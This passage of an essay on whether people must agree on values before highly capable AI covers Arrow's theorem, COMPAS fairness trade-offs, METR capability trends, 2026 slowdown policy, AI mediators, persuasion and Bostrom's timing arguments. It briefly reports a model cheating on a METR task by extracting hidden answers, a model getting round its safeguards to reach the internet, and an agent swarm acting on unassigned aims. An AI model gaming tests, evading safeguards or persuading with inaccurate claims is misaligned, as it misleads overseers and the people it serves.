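Two out of three groups prefer cutting the farms to cutting the cities, two prefer cutting the cities to cutting the fishery, and two prefer cutting the fishery to cutting the farms. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

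The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other rules have problems too. His theorem concerns rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes four conditions that such a rule might reasonably have to meet. It must work for any set of coherent individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must agree. No single person's preferences may always decide the result. How the rule ranks any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that no rule meets all four conditions, so even a more powerful computer could not find one that does.

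The theorem doesn't show that democracy is impossible or that every voting system is equally bad, though people sometimes read it that way. People's preferences often fit together well enough to avoid the problem. For example, if voters are only choosing how much water to release, and each prefers amounts closer to her own favourite, majority voting won't produce a cycle. A society can also decide which condition it is most willing to relax. It could award points for first and second place, and accept that adding a third option might change the order of the other two.

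Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule uses only people's rankings of the options. The rule therefore can't take into account that one person slightly prefers cutting the farms while another would be ruined by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that a planner may be justified in using more information, such as comparisons of how well off different people are. Arrow himself thought such comparisons were meaningless. The example with the two planners relied on them when it added the groups' welfare together.

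AI might make these comparisons more accurate by learning how a loss of water affects people's lives. This would be a great help, but it wouldn't settle how much one person's loss should count against another's gain. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their suffering if they knew that the AI gave more water to those who suffered most. Both difficulties would apply to Konya's table of humanity's preferences.

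### When two kinds of fairness conflict

People can agree that a decision should be fair and still want incompatible things. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, software used in American courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high-risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each went on to reoffend.

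The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true and that together they were no accident. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

- the base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend;
- the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the software rates low-risk;
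- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the software rates high-risk anyway.

Take a group of *N* people. *pN* of them will reoffend, and the software correctly rates (1 − FNR) × *pN* of these as high-risk. For every correct high-risk rating, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of people it wrongly rates high-risk. Dividing by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number who won't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

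FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, and compare an ordinary predictor with a much better one:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PPV 0.8, FNR 0.2 | 100 of 500 wrongly rated high-risk (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
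| PPV 0.95, FNR 0.05 | 25 of 500 (5%) | 10 of 800 (1.25%) |

The better predictor makes a quarter as many of these mistakes in each group, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75. But an innocent person in the first group is still four times as likely to get a high-risk rating, and that ratio stays the same however good the predictor becomes, until it is perfect and both rates are zero.

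The size of the gap matters as well as the ratio. If judges added two years to the sentence of everyone rated high-risk, people who would never have reoffended would serve an average of 4.8 extra months in the first group and 1.2 in the second with the ordinary predictor. With the better predictor, they would serve an average of 1.2 extra months and about nine extra days. Everybody therefore has a reason to want the better predictor, which reduces the unfairness but leaves open which kind of unfairness to accept.

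Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, if the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which pushed the ratio higher. Recorded reoffending depends on whom the police arrest, so the difference in base rates may partly reflect how the police treat each group.

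A court could equalise the false positive rates by requiring a higher score before it called someone in the first group high-risk. But then the same label would mean different things for different groups, and the court would miss more of the first group's reoffenders. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one." Anyone choosing between these errors has to consider how they affect people, and the choice might be different if a high-risk rating led to extra help instead of a longer sentence.

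Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability, such as the risk of reoffending. They considered three standards. In each group, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The average score of people who won't reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who will. A system can meet all three standards only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can't come close to meeting all three unless one of those conditions is nearly true.

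The proof doesn't depend on how anyone calculates the scores, so it applies to experienced judges, software and any future AI. Perfect prediction seems unlikely, since whether someone reoffends may depend on a job offer he hasn't received yet. Institutions could make the base rates more equal by improving schools, employment and policing, but a more accurate predictor would not change them.

### Growth and compensation

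Optimists can accept all of this and still think a capable AI would leave everyone better off. If it creates enough wealth, the winners can compensate the losers and still gain. In the earlier example, group 1 could accept the plan that gives it 24 and transfer 5 units to group 2, for a result of (19, 13). This is as good for group 2 as the equal plan and much better for group 1. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a small share of the gains might be enough to compensate everyone who loses.

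This is a strong reply where the problem is a shortage of ordinary goods. But the possibility of compensation helps the losers only if the winners actually compensate them. Maximising the total did not require the planner to ensure that group 2 was paid, so people would have to include payment in its instructions or enforce it themselves. They would need to be able to do so even after group 1 had become richer and more powerful. Kulveit and colleagues fear that most people's work or consent could stop being needed. If that happened to group 2, a promise from group 1 to pay them might not last.

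Enough of the compensation must also reach the losers. Group 1 would prefer the unequal plan as long as it gave up less than 11 units in compensation, and group 2 needs 5 units to be as well off as under the equal plan. So the deal can work if at least about 45% of what group 1 gives up reaches group 2. High taxes can also discourage people from producing wealth, as they did in the AI Economist's simulations, which leaves less to share.

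Money also compensates poorly for some losses. It doesn't restore an extinct species or a sacred place, and people who lose their rank cannot all buy it back. The hunger agency's pollinators cannot accept payment, and people who will need the topsoil in a hundred years cannot negotiate for it now. A planner could set something aside for them, but only if somebody had already decided that their interests count.

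AI may be able to design better compensation. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI learned to share out money in a way people would vote for. The experiment used a public goods game like Li and Shirado's, with four players and a common fund. But in some games, one player received 10 coins each round and the other three received as few as 2. Sharing the fund equally discouraged the rich player from contributing, and paying people back in proportion to what they put in kept the poor players poor. The AI's scheme rewarded players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, and paid very little to those who gave too small a fraction. It won more votes than the schemes the researchers had designed and the schemes of human players who tried running the fund themselves.

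This is encouraging, because the AI found a compromise that neither the researchers nor the players had thought of. But the poorer players had three of the four votes, and the researchers had chosen to let a simple majority decide. Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule can override minorities with legitimate objections. The rich player also had only coins at stake and no right to refuse. California's farm agencies can refuse, and they have not yet accepted Metropolitan's offer to pay for their part of the new cuts.

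## How fast people can agree, with and without AI

A capable AI could work out a fair payment for Imperial's farmers in an afternoon, but the farmers would still have to accept it, which might take years. Whether people can agree before AI becomes highly capable depends on how fast they reach agreement and how fast AI advances. People have some control over both, since they can slow AI development and may be able to use AI to reach agreement sooner.

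### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model many tasks, records how long skilled people need for each, and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

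The measure has serious limits. Models improve fastest at tasks with answers a computer can check, because developers can reward correct answers automatically. METR's update included some tasks that need judgement, and the models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also cheat. In METR's June tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved one task by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) concluded that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated such attempts.

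Results from inside the companies are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. So at a similar success rate, the agents handled real tasks at most about a tenth as long as those on METR's chart. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that the chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He is probably right about current ability, but a success rate that doubles in seven months still gives legislatures little time to act.

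Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one index. According to its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the best score was 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That rate of improvement is close to the pace since late 2024. The index has no natural unit, so it is more useful for noticing a change of pace than for judging how capable a model is.

Progress may be faster inside the companies than the public can see. METR recently investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). AI's work on AI research probably explains most of the increase. Someone who looked only at released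 models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. Outsiders cannot easily check these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades. In May, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at about 60% that an AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. These are forecasts of different events, and the institute sets a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Still, an agreement that takes ten years would come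 in plenty of time on the second forecast and much too late on the first.

### How fast people and institutions change

Waiting may not be enough for people to agree on values. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) used surveys of more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart overall. The gap grew most on questions about tolerance and self-expression, such as whether homosexuality or euthanasia is ever justifiable, and mainly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. For example, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis once considered it important for children to learn obedience at home. In later surveys the figures were 18% and 49%.

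Values converged within regions even as they diverged across the world. The surveys also compare national averages, which are weak evidence of whether any two people could settle a dispute. And nobody surveyed had the unlimited time and information that MacAskill and Yudkowsky imagine when they hope for convergence. But forty years of growing trade, education and travel did not bring the world closer to agreement on ultimate values, and on some important questions people now disagree more. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to wait for the most demanding degree of agreement.

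Agreeing on a single prohibition is easier, but it can still be slow. In April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came into force nine and a half years later, in October 1963. It left out underground tests, largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. A treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996, but thirty years later it is still not in force because several countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

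In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow finished the text of the first test ban treaty in ten days, so drafting didn't cause the delay. By then the Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders, who had also given up on banning underground tests. Governments can agree very quickly when they want the same narrow thing and can check compliance from a distance.

The European Union's AI Act shows how fast an established lawmaking procedure moves. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared partway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were mostly due to apply from August 2026. Just before that date, the EU postponed them to December 2027, and some to August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital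 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties will therefore start at least six and a half years after the law was proposed.

If METR's trend continued through the sixteen months from August 2026 to December 2027, the time horizon would grow about 22-fold, from a working week to roughly five months of work. The exact figure is unreliable because it is extrapolated from tests that overstate AI's abilities. Still, it shows that AI can change greatly during a delay that looks minor to EU policymakers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that the first policy measures on AI were already at least a year behind the technology.

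### What people did in 2026 to slow AI

By September, Amodei wanted to change the speed of AI as well as policy. He gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which links to a public appeal called *Pacing the Frontier*. The first is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The second is that the July attack on Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents can act together on aims nobody gave them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

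Amodei thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He argues that now even "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI, though most of his argument is about time for engineers.

His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could verify what the companies promise. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, as thezvi notes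 in *AI #197*. This is the beginning of an agreement on procedure, but it covers only how to check safety work, not who may order a company to stop.

The companies also slowed down on their own. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got round its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced it had put off the main training of its next model until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Neither company needed anyone outside it to agree, so both delays could happen quickly and can end just as quickly. Anthropic's delay is also partial, since smaller-scale research at the company continues and will make up some of the lost time (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*,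 2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is another agreement on procedure, and it is weak because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

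The United States and China agreed on less, but their agreement matters more, because neither can make the other obey a law. In late September they announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which show that the two governments could not agree on a name for the talks. The White House called them a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel is for sharing information and does not settle disputes, but it could still prevent a disaster if one government had to convince the other that an attack by an AI was an accident.

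After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. The agreement covers a single prohibition, which is vague because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is arguably "involved". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the prohibition. In the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Xi told Trump more generally that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control". Neither government has described a way to check compliance.

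*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. After a company trained a much more capable model, it would have to wait before using that model to help develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the wait would be 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency could extend it. Safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait.

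The length of the wait limits how many times a year a chain of models, each helping to build the next, can advance. A 90-day wait allows at most about four advances a year. A 14-day wait allows 26, which is probably no limit in practice, since training a large model takes longer than 14 days. The rule also doesn't limit the size of each advance. Amodei would therefore let regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't give the levels.

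OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, much as the *Statement on Superintelligence* did in 2025. They disagree about how much to slow down and why, but none of them asks the public to agree on ultimate values first.

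All of this happened in about three months, which is very fast for politics, but the quick agreements demanded little. Companies delayed their own work, leaders expressed a shared intention, and governments agreed to talk. The proposals that would bind a rival have not yet been adopted.

### The case against slowing down

Amodei considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI could bring enormous benefits in medicine, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. His critics use the same arguments against the slowdown he proposes.

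China is the hardest problem. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If American companies slowed down enough to add the extra year or two he wants and Chinese companies didn't, the Americans would lose their whole lead. His plan therefore depends on China slowing down too, either voluntarily or because American limits on chip exports force it to. These two approaches may conflict, since China has less reason to trust a country that is deliberately holding it back. The Commerce Department tightened the chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

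The Trump administration does not treat its talks with China as a reason to slow down. Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its own laboratories were the best defence against Chinese models. Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that he also told journalists "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that will find it hard to accept any limit that might make his country lose the race.

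The same problem exists between companies. Google has released four frontier models since mid-October while Anthropic has been waiting. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so a careful company that waits six weeks may lose its place to a less careful one. This is a good argument against expecting much from voluntary delays, but a weaker one against a law that binds everyone. Amodei accepts the point about voluntary delays, which is why he wants a law.

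Critics also ask who would control the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is the same problem as Bertrand Russell's puzzle about the physiologists. Le Pogam adds that established companies can afford lawyers and will write the rules to keep others out. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at the frontier, so a small firm could ignore it for years, but it would face the full cost of complying as soon as it began to compete with Anthropic.

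Others suspect Anthropic's motives. The company raised $81.3 billion in a share offering eleven days before Amodei's second essay, and *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. The suspicion is reasonable, though a company can profit from a policy that is also right. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects instead that even the standard Anthropic hopes others will copy is woefully inadequate, and thinks that racing to set an example pushes everyone else to race too.

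Delaying advanced AI has downsides, and whether it lowers the total risk depends on what people do with the extra time. If they could use AI to agree on values sooner, they would need a shorter delay.

### Experiments with AI mediators

The best evidence that AI could help people agree comes from an experiment at Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the AI mediator they built, the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain, mostly in groups of about five, discussed divisive questions such as immigration, the minimum wage and universal childcare.

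Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model read all the opinions and drafted statements that the group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the machine revised it. Combining the rankings is a small version of the problem in Arrow's theorem, with the important difference that the machine can write new options. A good draft may please everyone, which makes it easy to pick a winner.

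The researchers compared the machine with human mediators doing the same job. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and rated them clearer and fairer. Their opinions also moved closer together afterwards. The machine's revised statements gave critics in the minority somewhat more weight than their share of the group. The main results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population.

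Still, 56% is a modest win, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The machine did not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Most importantly, the participants only had to endorse a paragraph, and nobody lost water or money by agreeing. A mediator can often win support with a vaguer statement, and "everyone should bear a fair share of the cuts" would probably do very well among California's water agencies. Someone could test for this by asking each member of a group separately what their statement implied for a particular farm. Different answers would show that they had agreed on the wording without agreeing on what to do.

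In 2015, volunteers and officials in Taiwan used an online tool called Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. People submitted short statements and voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They could not reply to one another, which removed most of the incentive to pick fights. The software sorted them into groups by how they voted and showed everyone which statements had support across the groups.

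Counting support this way can change the result. Suppose 800 people form one group and 200 form another. Statement A is supported by 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one, and statement B by 60% of each. In a simple vote, A wins by 76% to 60%. One of the measures used with Polis instead multiplies the groups' shares, giving 0.18 for A and 0.36 for B, so B wins. Multiplying the shares rewards people for writing statements their opponents can accept. It also gives the small group a lot of influence, which may not be fair.

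Drivers and passengers who disagreed about Uber still agreed on insurance, registration and fair competition with taxis, and the government used these points in new rules. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (Horton, 2018) reports that the wider project had considered 26 issues by 2018, and that about 80% had led to some government action. But the government was free to ignore the results, and the agreement didn't end the dispute. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan for two months in 2017 after the government raised fines on the company.

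The original Polis did its sorting with ordinary statistics. In early 2025, the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, combined Polis with language models from Google's Jigsaw unit, which summarised the discussion. Nearly 8,000 residents, about a tenth of the city, submitted some 4,000 ideas for its future and cast more than a million votes in about a month. More than half of the ideas had the support of at least 80% of the people who voted on them. No town meeting could handle that many contributions, so AI clearly speeds up finding out what people already agree on. It helped that residents mostly suggested things they wanted. They had also chosen to take part, and they were not asked whose taxes should pay for their ideas.

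These projects shortened the stage of listening and drafting, but none has shown that AI helps a legislature or two hostile governments reach a binding agreement sooner. The nuclear test ban took nine and a half years, and the final drafting took only ten days of that, so faster drafting would have saved very little time. AI might have helped much more with the inspections. For example, better analysis of earthquake records could have made it easier to tell an underground test from an earthquake without sending inspectors into Soviet territory.

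### Agreement by persuasion

AI could also speed up agreement by persuading people. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The result therefore doesn't depend only on survey answers, though persuading someone to give a few dollars is much easier than persuading a farmer to give up his water.

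Good reasons can persuade people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,000 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with a language model, which responded to the specific evidence they gave. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated over 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true. People in this experiment changed their minds mostly because they learned something.

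But a more persuasive AI can also be less accurate. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models with nearly 77,000 people on more than 700 political issues. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A listener who can't check thirty claims in ten minutes feels they have been given reasons, whether or not the claims are true.

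This makes METR's result on philosophical arguments more worrying. A model that persuades better than an expert but judges arguments worse than an ordinary evaluator could lead a whole society to agree on a conclusion that doesn't follow. There is now some indirect evidence for Wei Dai's fear that AI will be good at sounding right about ethics before it is good at ethics.

People might also drift into agreement without anyone trying to persuade them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from what those people write. Suppose a farmer starts with no idea whether a fishery can survive lower flows, and her own observations make her 60% confident that it can. She asks an AI that learned from observations like hers, and it also gives 60%. If she treats this as independent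 evidence, she will raise her estimate to 69%. Developers then train the next model on what she and her neighbours write, and it gives 69% as well, so she moves to 84%. After another round she is 96% sure, although nobody has made any new observations of the fishery.

Qiu and colleagues simulated such loops, with language models playing the people, and also examined real conversations with ChatGPT. They found that the diversity of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower. This fits their hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a new version may attract different users, or the same users may bring it different work. If the loop is real, people could agree more easily but be less likely to notice a shared mistake. A narrow range of opinion would also make lock-in more likely, since few people would be left to argue for a change.

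Agreement is evidence that a plan is good when people reach it through reasons, but not when an AI merely persuades them. If two water agencies accept a plan because the forecast supports it, they will reconsider if the forecast turns out to be wrong. If they accept it because an AI was charming or relentless, the AI could have led them to the opposite plan just as easily, so their agreement reflects only the AI's aim. Such persuasion also gives whoever controls the AI an easy way to manufacture the "strong public buy-in" that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for.

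An experiment could distinguish people who agree because of good reasons from people who agree because an AI steered them. Researchers could randomly assign an AI to argue for cutting the farms' water in some groups and the cities' in others. Suppose support for cutting the farms' water ends up at 70% where the AI argued for it and 30% where it argued against it. The 40-point gap measures how far the AI can steer people. Part of that gap may be reasonable, because each group heard only half of the evidence. The researchers would then let every group hear the other side and see an independent check of the facts. If people were responding to reasons, most of the gap should close. If it stays near 40 points, people were sticking with whichever side they heard first.

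They could also tell participants afterwards which of the AI's claims were false, and see whether those who had relied on those claims changed their minds. A month later, they could ask people to explain the opposing view well enough to satisfy someone who holds it, which should be fairly easy for people who have weighed both sides. An AI mediator that passed such tests would sometimes leave a group divided, when the evidence was weak or the members really wanted different things. A company that markets its mediator on how often groups agree would therefore have a reason to prefer one that failed the tests.

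## How the order changes the risk

Building a mediator that passes such tests, writing better laws, and finding a reliable method of AI alignment would all take time. Whether that time is worth taking depends on how the danger changes in the meantime.

There are several reasons to agree on values before highly capable AI arrives. The aims people first give it may stay in force long after they regret them, and whoever owns it first may become too powerful to remove. Rivals afraid of coming second may also neglect safety. But waiting is also risky, because it leaves people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that a capable AI might have reduced.

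### Which danger to face first

Bostrom gave the best-known argument about the order of arrival in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compares superintelligence with other technologies that could end humanity, such as advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, so people who build superintelligence first have to survive only one of the two dangers. They have to survive both if they build nanotechnology first, because it could not protect them from a superintelligence.

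Suppose nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence has a 20% chance. Suppose also that if humanity survives superintelligence, nanotechnology is no longer a threat. If superintelligence comes first, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. So superintelligence should come first even though it is more dangerous. But this assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If the extra years before it arrived cut its risk to 10%, having nanotechnology first would be slightly better, with a 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, chance of survival.

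Bostrom thought there were strong reasons to expect the risk to fall over several decades. Researchers would have longer to work out how to control a superintelligence. People might also become less violent, cooperate better across borders and think more clearly about global dangers, though he says that the weight of this point depends on how optimistic one is about such trends. (The surveys showing that values have moved apart since 1981 are not encouraging.)

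Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks explains why only some dangers depend on how long we are exposed to them. A soldier with his head above the parapet faces a state risk, because a sniper is more likely to hit him the longer he stays there. Asteroids and war between rival nuclear powers are state risks for humanity. Crossing a minefield is a step risk. Running across twice as fast doesn't halve the danger, but spending a week finding a map might. Bostrom thought the arrival of superintelligence would be a step risk if it happened quickly. He also thought state risk in 2014 was low enough that a ten-year delay would add very little to it.

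How much a delay helps depends on what people need to learn. Countries may need generations of experience to learn to live without war, and greater intelligence might not speed this up much. Nobody can practise controlling a real superintelligence, so that problem takes foresight and theory, and the amount of good research matters more than the number of years. Bostrom draws this contrast in a discussion of cognitive enhancement, but it also applies to the question of whether people must align with each other first. AI assistants might do decades of alignment research in a year or two, but they could not give two governments decades of experience of keeping promises to each other. A pause long enough to solve AI alignment may therefore be much too short for people to align with each other.

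Some people doubt that the background danger is as low as Bostrom thought. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have found no sign of another civilisation, so some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, most civilisations like ours presumably fail at it. A runaway AI probably isn't what stops them, because it would spread through space too, and we would see it. In that case, the other dangers would be worse than they look. But the hard step may well be behind us (it could be the origin of life, for example), and a commenter on the post pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread through space.

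The background danger may also rise as AI improves. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (2023), a commentary from the think tank FAI, warns that AI no better than human experts could overwhelm the institutions people will need to handle later AI. Companies could run billions of copies of such an AI as workers and cause thousands of years' worth of economic change in a few months. If this is right, stopping AI development at that level could leave people with AI strong enough to disrupt their governments but too weak to protect them.

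### How long to wait

An invented example shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Let *r* be the chance of a catastrophe in each year of waiting, and let *s*(*t*) be the chance that the arrival of highly capable AI ends in catastrophe if it happens after *t* years. Then

survival = (1 − *r*)^*t* × (1 − *s*(*t*))

Suppose *r* is 0.2%, and *s* is 20% today and halves every ten years.

| Years of delay | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk of the transition | Overall survival |
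|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 98% | 10% | 88% |
| 20 | 96% | 5% | 91% |
| 30 | 94% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 40 | 92% | 1.25% | 91% |

Waiting another year improves the overall chance of survival as long as the drop in transition risk outweighs the added background risk. In this example, that holds for about 28 years. If *r* is 1%, the best delay is only about 7 years, and it gives an 82% chance of survival, barely better than going ahead at once. If *r* is above roughly 1.7%, any delay makes things worse. If *s* never falls, waiting only reduces the chance of survival, from 80% to 74% after 40 years at the lower background risk.

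The assumption that *s* halves every ten years matters a great deal, and nobody has measured the actual rate. People who think the danger is mainly technical may expect *s* to fall quickly, since alignment research can move fast, but those who think it comes mainly from human division should expect a slower fall. If *s* halved only every 50 years, the best delay would be about 33 years, and it would raise the chance of survival from 80% to just 82%. So the people who most want humanity to agree on values first may have the least to gain from waiting, unless they can show that agreement on a procedure or a prohibition would cut the risk sooner.

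Binder (2021) used an earlier model of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. For example, a company that would never launch an AI with a 30% chance of disaster might launch it once a new technique had cut the chance to 10%.

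The worked example leaves out several important things. AI may arrive gradually, which would split one large step into many small ones and let people learn from each. People may also keep improving chips and algorithms during a pause. Developers could then leap to much more capable AI when the pause ended, with less chance to adapt along the way, so *s* might rise during the wait. The example counts survival under a permanent dictatorship as a success. It also leaves out the diseases an AI might cure, so a year's delay appears harmless to anyone who doesn't die in a global catastrophe.

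### What waiting costs people alive now

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that a superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so building one is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. In his 2014 book he mostly took an impersonal perspective, which counts future people equally, but he noted even then that the person-affecting perspective favours speed.

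He first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that if all goes well they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

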